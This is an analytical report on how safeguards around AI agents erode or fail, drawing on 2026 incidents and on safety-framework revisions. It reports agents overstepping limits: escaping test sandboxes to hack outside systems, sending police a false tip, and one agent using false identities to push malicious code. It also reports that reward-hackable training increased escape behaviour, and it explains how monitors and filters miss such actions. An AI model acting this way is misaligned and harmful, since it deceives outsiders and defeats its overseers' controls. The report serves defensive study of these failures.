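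This is fairly reassuring, though a sample of 30 is small. If 20 of the 378 exercise transcripts had been real misuse disguised as testing, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all nearly one time in five. The result also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the actual risk, but says that finding it makes it more likely that similar gaps exist.

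This case is the closest to drift, but whether it was drift depends on the history of the flag that let the traffic bypass the check. If engineers created the flag for a few employees and others gradually extended it to 50,000 contractors, no single decision removed the safeguard. If the flag covered the contractors from the day the filters started, it was one mistake that lasted eleven months.

A second failure on the same platforms, unlike the first, involved deliberate misuse. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes, so once again almost all the delay came before anyone there knew about it.

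### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for submitting information about the case. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

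The safeguard here was a set of written instructions. They prohibited the model from logging in or sharing personal information, and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that they also prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content. No instruction prohibited submitting forms, so the gap was there from the start and did not result from erosion. Whoever wrote the instructions had apparently not considered that submitting a form could do harm without an account or personal data, yet had given the model access to live websites.

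Another case in the same disclosure shows that adding the rule might not have been enough. In a separate evaluation, Haiku 4.5 had instructions in its context to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It seems to have tried to follow the rule, but that required identifying the last click in advance, and the websites didn't work as it assumed. A block on submissions in the harness would not have depended on the model identifying that click.

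Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police the following week. The department called the delay unacceptable. The department's own safeguard had worked, since its system had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the unit that handles urgent information. As a result, the police had no reason to complain, and only people at Anthropic were likely to discover the problem.

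The scale of the work may explain some of the delay. A false tip is a few lines in one transcript among millions, and a search for hacking would miss it. Anthropic reasonably rates the October cases as much less serious than the break-ins, but they are closer to the boiler company's situation, in which an assistant with ordinary tools and an ordinary task does something nobody thought to forbid.

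### Safeguards switched off on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately chose conditions that others had discovered by accident. In July it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some of the developers' safeguards disabled. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

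The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. Testers who want to know the most a model can do have good reason to remove its restraints. The institute also published its account on 4 August, at most five weeks after the runs. Even so, the agents went beyond what the institute intended, which did not include deceiving a stranger. The last safeguard in that run was a person outside the experiment who had not agreed to take part.

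The result also helps explain the Anthropic incidents. In both cases, agents that could reach real systems sometimes acted against them. Outsiders were affected whether the connection was open by design or by mistake, but they waited longer for an explanation when it was a mistake, because testers who didn't know the network was open had less reason to read the logs.

### What the cases can't show

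The table puts the five cases side by side.

| Case | Safeguard that should have held | What people assumed | Time until discovery | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Isolation from the internet | The test machines were offline | Up to 12 weeks or more for those found in July, and 6 to 8 months for the fourth | One error that persisted |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation from the internet and between agents | Agents would use the store only for software | 9 days from the break-in, about 8 weeks from the first sighting of agents online | Bypass, after missed warnings |
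| Anthropic's feedback platforms | Filter for biological weapons | Only internal users were exempt | 11 months | Bypass, possibly through drift |
| False police tip | Written instructions | The list of forbidden actions was complete | 72 days | A missing rule |
| UK AI Security Institute | Limits of the task | Agents would keep to the exercise | At most 5 weeks until publication | Deliberate test setting |

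At most one or two of these cases are drift, and none shows a rule disappearing from an agent's context through compaction. Erosion may seldom do harm outside experiments, but it is equally possible that it is rarely reported. A break-in is easier to recognize because it has a victim, a date and a trail of network traffic. When the boiler company's assistant sends a complaint history to a repair firm it works with every week, nobody involved is likely to notice anything worth reporting.

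The cases also come mostly from tests and internal work at a few organisations that had reduced their safeguards and kept detailed transcripts. Companies that merely use AI agents often have neither the transcripts nor the staff to search them, so these reports can't show whether safeguards at those companies fail more or less often.

Dividing incidents by runs doesn't give a usable rate either. Anthropic's first review found 6 affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while the British institute found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but Anthropic counted break-ins among all the runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while the institute counted any unauthorised action in runs where it had deliberately provided that access. Four of Anthropic's six runs also repeated a single exercise with the same accidental target,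 so they can hardly be treated as independent observations.

The timing of the reports is also a poor guide to whether failures are increasing. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had disclosed one. The January incident came to light in August because METR was about to receive the transcripts. One disclosure leads to others, so a cluster of reports in one summer may reflect more searching rather than more failures. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's note, points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

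A lack of reported incidents also doesn't mean that none occurred. Anthropic argued in its August risk report, in part, that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) replies that the company had not noticed its models hacking real websites until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. An expert quoted in Mint, via Reuters, suspects that leading developers have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. He may well be right, but his suspicion is no basis for estimating how many. Developers that search hard and publish what they find will also look worse than those that do neither.

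Even the delays in the table are probably shorter than typical, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has already discovered. A failure in July 2026 that takes a year to find will not appear in any list until July 2027, so a list compiled in 2026 favours failures that people found quickly.

Estimating frequency would require a random sample of sessions, including ones that nobody had reason to suspect, and reviewers who apply the same definition to all of them. On 16 October, according to Eurasia Review, three US government agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", defined as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an attacker. This definition would cover the break-ins but not the feedback platforms, where the filter was off for eleven months but, as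 far as anyone knows, no agent did anything wrong.

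## Evidence on the organisations that build these systems

Several of the failures in 2026 began with people who left a network connected or misread a warning. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are organised in a way that makes such failures likely. It applies Vaughan's idea that people come to accept a warning when nothing goes wrong to the companies that develop the most advanced models.

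They describe four mechanisms. *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to delay a release have to prove it is dangerous. *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Under *structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term, the ordinary division of work keeps people who could act on a risk from learning of it, even though nobody is hiding it. *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs when a regulator grows so close to an industry that it stops checking the industry's claims.

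Barkett and colleagues illustrate the mechanisms with the *Challenger* launch, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They then look for the same mechanisms in AI development.

| Mechanism | Main evidence from AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | A 2016 model of an AI race, writing about competition, government strategies | Theory and public documents |
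| False assurance | Research on what benchmarks miss, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident | Documents, though not about what managers believed |
| Structural secrecy | Public statements by safety researchers who resigned | Testimony from a few people |
| Erosion of oversight | Safety policies that companies write and enforce themselves | Company documents and commentary |

None of this evidence comes from observing an AI company at work, so the link between the old disasters and AI companies is mainly an analogy. OpenAI's report shows that agents escaped from a test environment, but not that earlier successes had made managers complacent. "Erosion" also poorly describes oversight that was never strong, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic".

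They concede that "consistency is not proof", since companies that were learning from experience could leave much the same evidence. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. But the review collected studies that applied the idea of normalization, so it was likely to find normalization.

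*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws similar lessons from Boeing and Chernobyl. Its evidence from technology companies includes a 2018 report that Meta's chief operating officer had named her conference room "Only Good News". This anecdote is weak evidence of how AI safety teams work now.

### Competition and release deadlines

Competition is the best documented of the conditions that might produce drift, because one company has written that it changed its rules partly because of it. Most leading developers publish a safety framework that states which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and in February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer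 paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition can also affect how a company judges its own models. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to slow down or pause if it decided that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. This is rare first-hand evidence, but it comes from one person, and it supported the change he wanted.

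If he is right, making a rule strict can also weaken it. The more a company stands to lose by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold, the stronger the temptation to conclude that the model hasn't. This pressure would erode the assessment first and leave the rule's wording unchanged.

The evidence on deadlines is more limited. Until October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. It then changed the interval to six months, explaining in its changelog that the shorter one forced teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. In July 2026, it also decided that a risk report could describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so that staff would not have to add recent changes at short notice. Both changelog entries show that deadlines strained safety work, but these were deadlines for assessments,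 and Anthropic does not mention pressure to release a model in either entry.

Other work argues from incentives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that many AI startups are losing money fast, so their managers may worry about survival as well as market share. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), which Barkett and colleagues cite for production pressure, warns of a race to the bottom. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures whether companies under more pressure weaken their safeguards more.

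### Constraints that no single team owns

Evidence about divided ownership also comes mainly from Karnofsky. He describes the work of making Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build classifiers into the production systems, keep their running costs low and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms and decide which customers deserved exemptions. The company also had to ensure that partners offering its models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. The people involved had different managers, priorities and beliefs about what was dangerous.

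Karnofsky thinks that without a declared company goal, some teams would have prioritised this and others wouldn't, leaving the models easy to jailbreak. The boiler company's rule about customer data also depends on several teams, but nobody there is responsible for coordinating them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, takes part in decisions across departments.

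Such an officer can protect a constraint only on the routes they know about, and having one did not prevent every gap. The biological weapons filters were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while this coordination was under way.

People who share responsibility for a constraint may also disagree about what it requires. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues thought the "ASL-3" security standard should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights. Others thought the standard was less demanding, and he says the company probably met that lower target without some of the measures it was working on. Each group could have reported progress in good faith while measuring it against a different target.

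Company growth may make this harder. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when one team's assumptions don't match another's.

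All this evidence comes from one company, and from people with a stake in its reputation. It shows how divided ownership could weaken a safeguard, but nobody has compared failure rates between constraints with one owner and those with several.

### The running cost of checks

Running a safeguard can be expensive, which gives a company a reason to use it less. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic's classifiers originally added 23 percent to the computing needed to run a model. A newer version adds about 1 percent. It runs a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flags.

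Suppose the heavier analysis would still add 23 percent if it ran on all traffic. To keep the total overhead to 1 percent, the company could then run it on at most 1/23, or about 4 percent, of traffic, even if the light check added nothing. The other 96 percent would depend on the light check alone. The saving removes a strong reason to switch the safeguard off, but it also makes the light check more important. If that check no longer suited a new model, anything it missed would never reach the better second stage.

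Besides computing, companies have to pay for storing records of what their agents do and for people to review alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen give no price for either, though they report that 71 percent of analysts in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout. They also report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. The total cost of monitoring could therefore rise even as each check becomes cheaper. In a plan they quote for monitoring its own agents, Google DeepMind expects to need "increasingly costly measures".

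Checks also slow agents down, as Zhang and colleagues' monitor for unsafe combinations did. False alarms inconvenience customers, and exempting a customer is usually quicker than improving the classifier. A series of such exemptions could weaken a filter even if nobody changes its code.

Srikumar and Nguyen claim that engineering budgets, rather than risk, now determine what companies monitor. That may well be true, but their article is an analysis for policymakers and does not survey budgets. Evidence that cost causes drift would have to show companies cutting back on checks as those checks became more expensive. The classifier figures show a company responding to high costs by redesigning the check instead.

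### Outside vendors and evaluators

The incidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations showed that a mistake by an outside evaluator can expose a developer. But outsiders can also catch a developer's own mistakes, so relying on them less doesn't necessarily make a developer safer. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face from tests that OpenAI ran itself.

Company documents show that promises to involve outsiders can weaken. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, found that the second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tracked revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind and found, among other changes,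 a weaker commitment to have outside teams test safeguards. A change in a document may not change what a company does, and companies may test more than they promise.

Evaluators depend on developers too. Barkett and colleagues argue that people mostly learn to assess advanced models by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only under certain conditions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the company will in the meantime be "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that there are not yet well-established organisations for this work, but Williams and Freund think the company could do more to help create them.

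About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't assess outcomes, so it could miss drift that occurs even when the procedures are followed.

Companies that rent a model have less information for investigating failures. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, several firms often hold the records needed to reconstruct what an agent did, and they don't share them. A customer may therefore be unable to tell whether a failure began in its own harness or with a supplier.

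### Staff turnover and forgotten reasons

A safeguard is easier to remove when nobody remembers what it was for. If the engineer who wrote the boiler company's filter left, a successor might delete an odd-looking line that had fixed a serious leak. This is a familiar problem in software, but there appears to be no published study of whether staff turnover weakens safeguards at AI companies.

Barkett and colleagues suggest using the public statements of people who left OpenAI, such as Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, as evidence. Several departing researchers described standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. Their departures may also be a result of drift rather than a cause of it, since they left because they thought standards had already slipped.

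Anthropic's policy is a partial counterexample. Karnofsky joined full-time in January 2025, more than a year after the policy's first version, but he had helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023. He knew the original reasons well and came to think that some of them were mistaken. The company also records in its changelog why it changed many of its rules. According to one entry, the company set an early threshold for autonomous behaviour to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threats. A new employee can read this and judge whether the reason still holds.

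Writing reasons down may also discourage careless changes. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that they would have to explain a proposed change in the next update. In contrast, xAI published no account of any of the four revisions that Zhu examined, though its staff may have recorded their reasons privately.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

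Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved strong protection against theft by governments into the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example while it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

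In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests were too ambiguous to show when a model crossed a threshold. In May 2025 the company tightened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but more than nine months later it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic says it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

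Critics mostly object to how the company had presented the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi) credits the company for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge, but argues that people had relied on the pledge. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable but that Anthropic should still answer for breaking it. The post also recalls that many people had earlier believed, wrongly, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

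Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding, but argues that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and that rigid promises can force a company to put effort into the wrong things. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic answers that people expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the central pledge. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of people who made plans because of the pledge. An earlier post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, had warned that the policy didn't strictly require a pause. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because the policy's text contained exceptions that employees seem to have left out when they described it.

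Identifiable people proposed, argued for and announced the decision to drop the pledge, so it was not drift. The earlier history is less clear-cut, as the table shows.

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What it added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Widened an exception for competitors' behaviour, and doubled the three-month interval between assessments | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
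| 2.1, March 2025 | Stopped promising to define the next safety level's tests in advance | A threshold for help with weapons to state programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Nothing listed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing listed | The power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to represent the public interest, to request outside review |
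| 3.4, July 2026 | Gave complete risk reports to fewer staff | A duty to disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Each step had a defensible reason. For example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders because it thought theft by employees contributed little to the risks the standard addressed. It did so in the same month it put the standard into effect, when a company would be most tempted to make it easier to meet.

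The exception for competitors is the closest thing to drift. Williams and Freund trace its growth from the first version, in which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it might do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in that version, but not this one. The exception had made the pledge much weaker before the company dropped it.

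A series of reasonable revisions can therefore produce a result that nobody would have chosen at the start, so it matters whether anyone compares the result with the original and decides to accept it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it reviewed the aims of the first policy and explained which had failed. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

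### Counting changes to safety policies

Zhu's study is the broadest evidence on whether such policies tend to weaken. It covers all twelve developers that published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, seven of which had released more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and classified each change that affected what a company had promised. Of the 306 such changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment.

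That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they all count as tightening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to about 48 percent. Neither figure measures safety, because dropping one promise to pause could matter more than adding ten promises to publish something. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker when it became stronger in one way and weaker in another, but leaving those cases out lowers the share only from 75 percent to 70 percent.

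For eight of the revisions, the developer published some account of its changes. These accounts left out 30 percent of the changes and described another 34 percent too vaguely to show which commitment had changed or how. They left out or only vaguely described 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu points out that structural secrecy could explain the gaps, but not why they favour the company. Organisations that want to look good would produce this pattern, but so would staff who are keener to describe their new projects.

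A developer can announce a revision without identifying every change in it. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pledge to pause, but its account of version 3.0 didn't identify 27 of the 86 changes that Zhu found. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, but it hasn't published one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

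No person other than the author independently classified the changes, which is a serious weakness of the study. The other coders were Claude models, made by one of the companies under study. They agreed well on the direction of changes but less well on whether a company had announced them.

Zhu's data can also only partly test whether companies are normalizing risk. Barkett and colleagues predict that revisions will follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and will follow competitors' moves if they are normalizing risk. The weakening fits normalization, but nobody has yet compared the dates of the revisions with the dates of safety findings and competitors' moves. Anthropic's version 3.0 would be hard to classify because the company cited both ambiguous test results and competition.

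The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened earlier commitments. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The grades are expert opinions rather than audit results, and not all of them show decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

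### Whether tighter safeguards stay tight

Some frameworks have become stricter. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Meta's 2026 revision strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might consider a pause even when its policy didn't require one. These cases are evidence against any theory that competition pushes every safeguard in the same direction.

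Companies also tighten controls after incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so after the break-ins of 2026, but the new controls are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. An incident draws attention and money to a problem, but if the precautions work and no more incidents follow, a later manager may wonder why the company still pays for them. This would be false assurance from prior success, because the precautions would be the reason there were no more incidents.

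The protections against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 have a longer record, although the company adopted them as a precaution, not in response to an incident. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve them, and Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 did not lower any of the company's existing safeguards. The classifiers now cost less to run, which probably makes the protections easier to keep.

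Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, reversing the previous year's improvement. Safeguards may not follow the same pattern, because disclosure is easier to cut than a safeguard that customers or regulators depend on.

To test this properly, researchers would list the controls that companies added after incidents and check one and two years later whether they were still running, and on which traffic. Reading the policies would not be enough, because a policy can require a filter that isn't running, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

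## Evidence on measures that detect or slow drift

To find out whether a filter is still running, a company has to check the system itself, not just its own policy, and keep checking as the parts change. Most methods for this come from software and safety engineering, and there are few measurements of how well they work on composed AI systems. These methods also depend on lists, tests and reviewers, which can go out of date like any other part of the system.

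### A register of constraints

A constraint register has one entry for each rule. The entry names the rule's owner, the component that enforces it and the assumptions that component depends on. The boiler company's register might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Send no customer data outside the company |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Enforced by | E-mail filter |
| Assumptions | Customer numbers have eight digits, and text leaves only by e-mail |
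| Last tested | 3 March |

Before changing the number format, the database team could search the register for "customer numbers" and find the filter. The engineer who added the courier tool could have found the assumption about e-mail. Naming an owner also settles who has to repair the filter.

The support for registers is indirect. Several of the failures in 2026 involved an unwritten assumption, such as the belief that test machines were offline. Participants at a May 2026 workshop stressed the need for detailed records of deployed models, agents, identities and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. That month, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in four other countries published guidance on adopting AI agents. TechInformed reports that the guidance recommends lists of approved tools and an inventory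 of each system's software components. Such an inventory is a good start, but it doesn't show which rules depend on which components.

A register can contain only what people know about. The filter's designers may not have recorded "text leaves only by e-mail" because they never thought of it as an assumption. Companies can overlook entire AI agents too. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, in which 82 percent of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about. Entries also go out of date, and an outdated entry may be worse than none if a reader trusts it.

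### Contracts between components

Some assumptions are precise enough for a program to check. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose a checkpoint, which they call a "symbolic seam", wherever data passes from one component to another. They write it as

φ : T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

The seam φ receives data of a declared type, T_in, and applies version v of a set of constraints, C. It returns data of another declared type, the result of the check, and a record of the evidence and the version applied. If the boiler company's contract had stated that customer numbers have eight digits, the first number containing a letter would have failed the check, and the filter's owner could have heard about it that day.

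The contracts should also reduce retesting. Schuler and colleagues discuss an office assistant whose employer introduces a new approval rule. If the employer's policies are scattered across prompts, nobody knows what an edit will affect. With seams, the employer issues a new version of the constraints, reruns the tests at the affected boundaries and returns to the old version if the tests fail. A team that replaces a model would need to retest only that model and the adjoining seams if the contract stays the same.

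That condition can be hard to meet because a new model can produce output in the same format with different errors. The probes that Shire and Kim tested still produced ordinary scores after a model update, but often with more false alarms. Schuler and colleagues would therefore include statistical properties in the contract. Checking these properties takes many observations. If the contract allows 1 percent false alarms and the true rate has doubled to 2 percent, the company needs about 1,000 harmless prompts to have a good chance of noticing.

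The proposal has no measured results yet. In his dissertation plan, *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler accepts that an unchanged format can conceal a shift that requires broader testing. He intends to compare the parts that the contracts mark for retesting with a list compiled by hand, and to count the faults that the narrower tests miss. That count matters most, because a company that trusts the contracts will stop testing everything else.

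Contracts can also loosen. If a check blocks orders on a busy morning, the quickest fix is to change "eight digits" to "any text". The check then accepts every number, and the filter is as outdated as before. The version history would at least show who made the change.

### Comparing the design with the running system

A contract doesn't cover a connection that nobody declared, such as the courier tool's direct link to the courier's server. A program can find such links by using code, settings and network logs to list the actual connections, then comparing the list with the design. A connection missing from the design may be a bypass, and one in the design that carries no traffic may lead to a safeguard that has stopped running.

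Anthropic reported a limited check of this kind in August. It ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations to find failures in the isolation of the test environments. It found no case of a model breaking out in evaluations that ran in its standard isolation software. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The engineers had presumably not known about these gaps, so the check was worthwhile. But it could find only the gaps that agents had happened to use, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

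The comparison becomes easier if unknown routes don't work. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so someone has to approve each new connection. But the list of approved connections can grow for years, because people ask for additions when their work is blocked, while old entries inconvenience nobody.

The comparison can also fail at the last step, when people review the differences. Most differences will be harmless, so reviewers may start to dismiss them. An engineer may also clear an alert by adding the courier link to the design, which makes the bypass official but leaves it unfiltered.

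### Retesting after every change

A company can also require tests of its safeguards before any change to a model, prompt, tool or permission takes effect. Nobody can test every combination, so the tests have to concentrate on the parts that depend on whatever changed. Zhang and colleagues' monitor used a map of possible interactions to select what to test, and a register or a set of contracts could serve the same purpose.

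Anthropic's experience shows both the value of systematic retesting and how it breaks down. The company trains models partly in environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that scores the result. Some environments are faulty and reward cheating. Anthropic automatically reviewed every environment before and during training, but by spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the review could vet them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review and required every repaired environment to pass it again before returning to use.

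During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using in training. This is one of the few measured results for any method in this field, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of the faults were new and how many the old review had missed from the start. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

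An experiment suggests that faulty training environments can make a model misbehave more. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training misbehaved less. The comparison isolates the effect of the training fairly well. But because the faulty environments were concentrated, the result provides little evidence about the harm from a smaller share mixed in with sound ones.

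One clean retest is weak evidence when the component is a language model. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at the workshop also said that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a change causes a failure in 10 percent of runs, a single retest will miss it 90 percent of the time. The company would need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

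Retesting also depends on somebody noticing a change. A supplier may update a rented model without changing its name, the assistant may save a new lesson in its memory, or the courier may add a field to its form. No engineer at the boiler company has changed anything in these cases, so nothing triggers the tests.

### Harmless tests of a safeguard

To catch unnoticed changes, a company can also test its safeguards at random times by planting harmless actions that they should stop. Suppose the boiler company's assistant can send text through 50 fields in e-mails, web forms and uploads, using any of 20 accounts, for a total of 1,000 routes. If the notes field in the courier form is unchecked for every account, 20 routes, or 2 percent, are uncovered.

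An engineer invents a customer, picks a route at random and tries to use it to send that customer's number to someone else. A working safeguard would block the attempt. If the attempt succeeds, only the invented customer's data leaves the company, and the engineer cancels any booking that went through.

Each test has a 98 percent chance of landing on a covered route. If the engineer runs 100 tests and allows repeats, the chance that at least one finds the gap is

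1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Even if the safeguards stop all 100, the company can't conclude that every route has a check. If a share u of the routes had no check, the probability of 100 clean results would be (1 − u)¹⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when u ≈ 0.03, so at 95 percent confidence, up to about 3 percent of routes could lack a check.

| Tests | Chance of finding a 2% gap | Upper bound if no test gets through |
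|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

With only 1,000 routes, a program could test each one. Random tests become useful when there are many more, for example because a filter may recognise a customer number in one kind of message but not in another.

All these figures assume that the engineer picks from every route. If the list of fields predates the courier tool, it contains only the 49 covered fields, and no number of tests drawn from it will find the gap. After 100,000 clean results, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0.003 percent for the routes on the list, while the true figure across all routes would still be 2 percent.

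Uncovered routes are also more likely than others to be missing from the list, because an engineer who forgets to connect a new tool to the filter will probably also forget to tell the testers about it. No number of tests on customer traffic would have revealed the gap that The Next Web reported in Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

The same problem affects tests of a model's behaviour. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. It has since added tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This exercise should help catch a repeat, but Anthropic designed it after learning about the failure.

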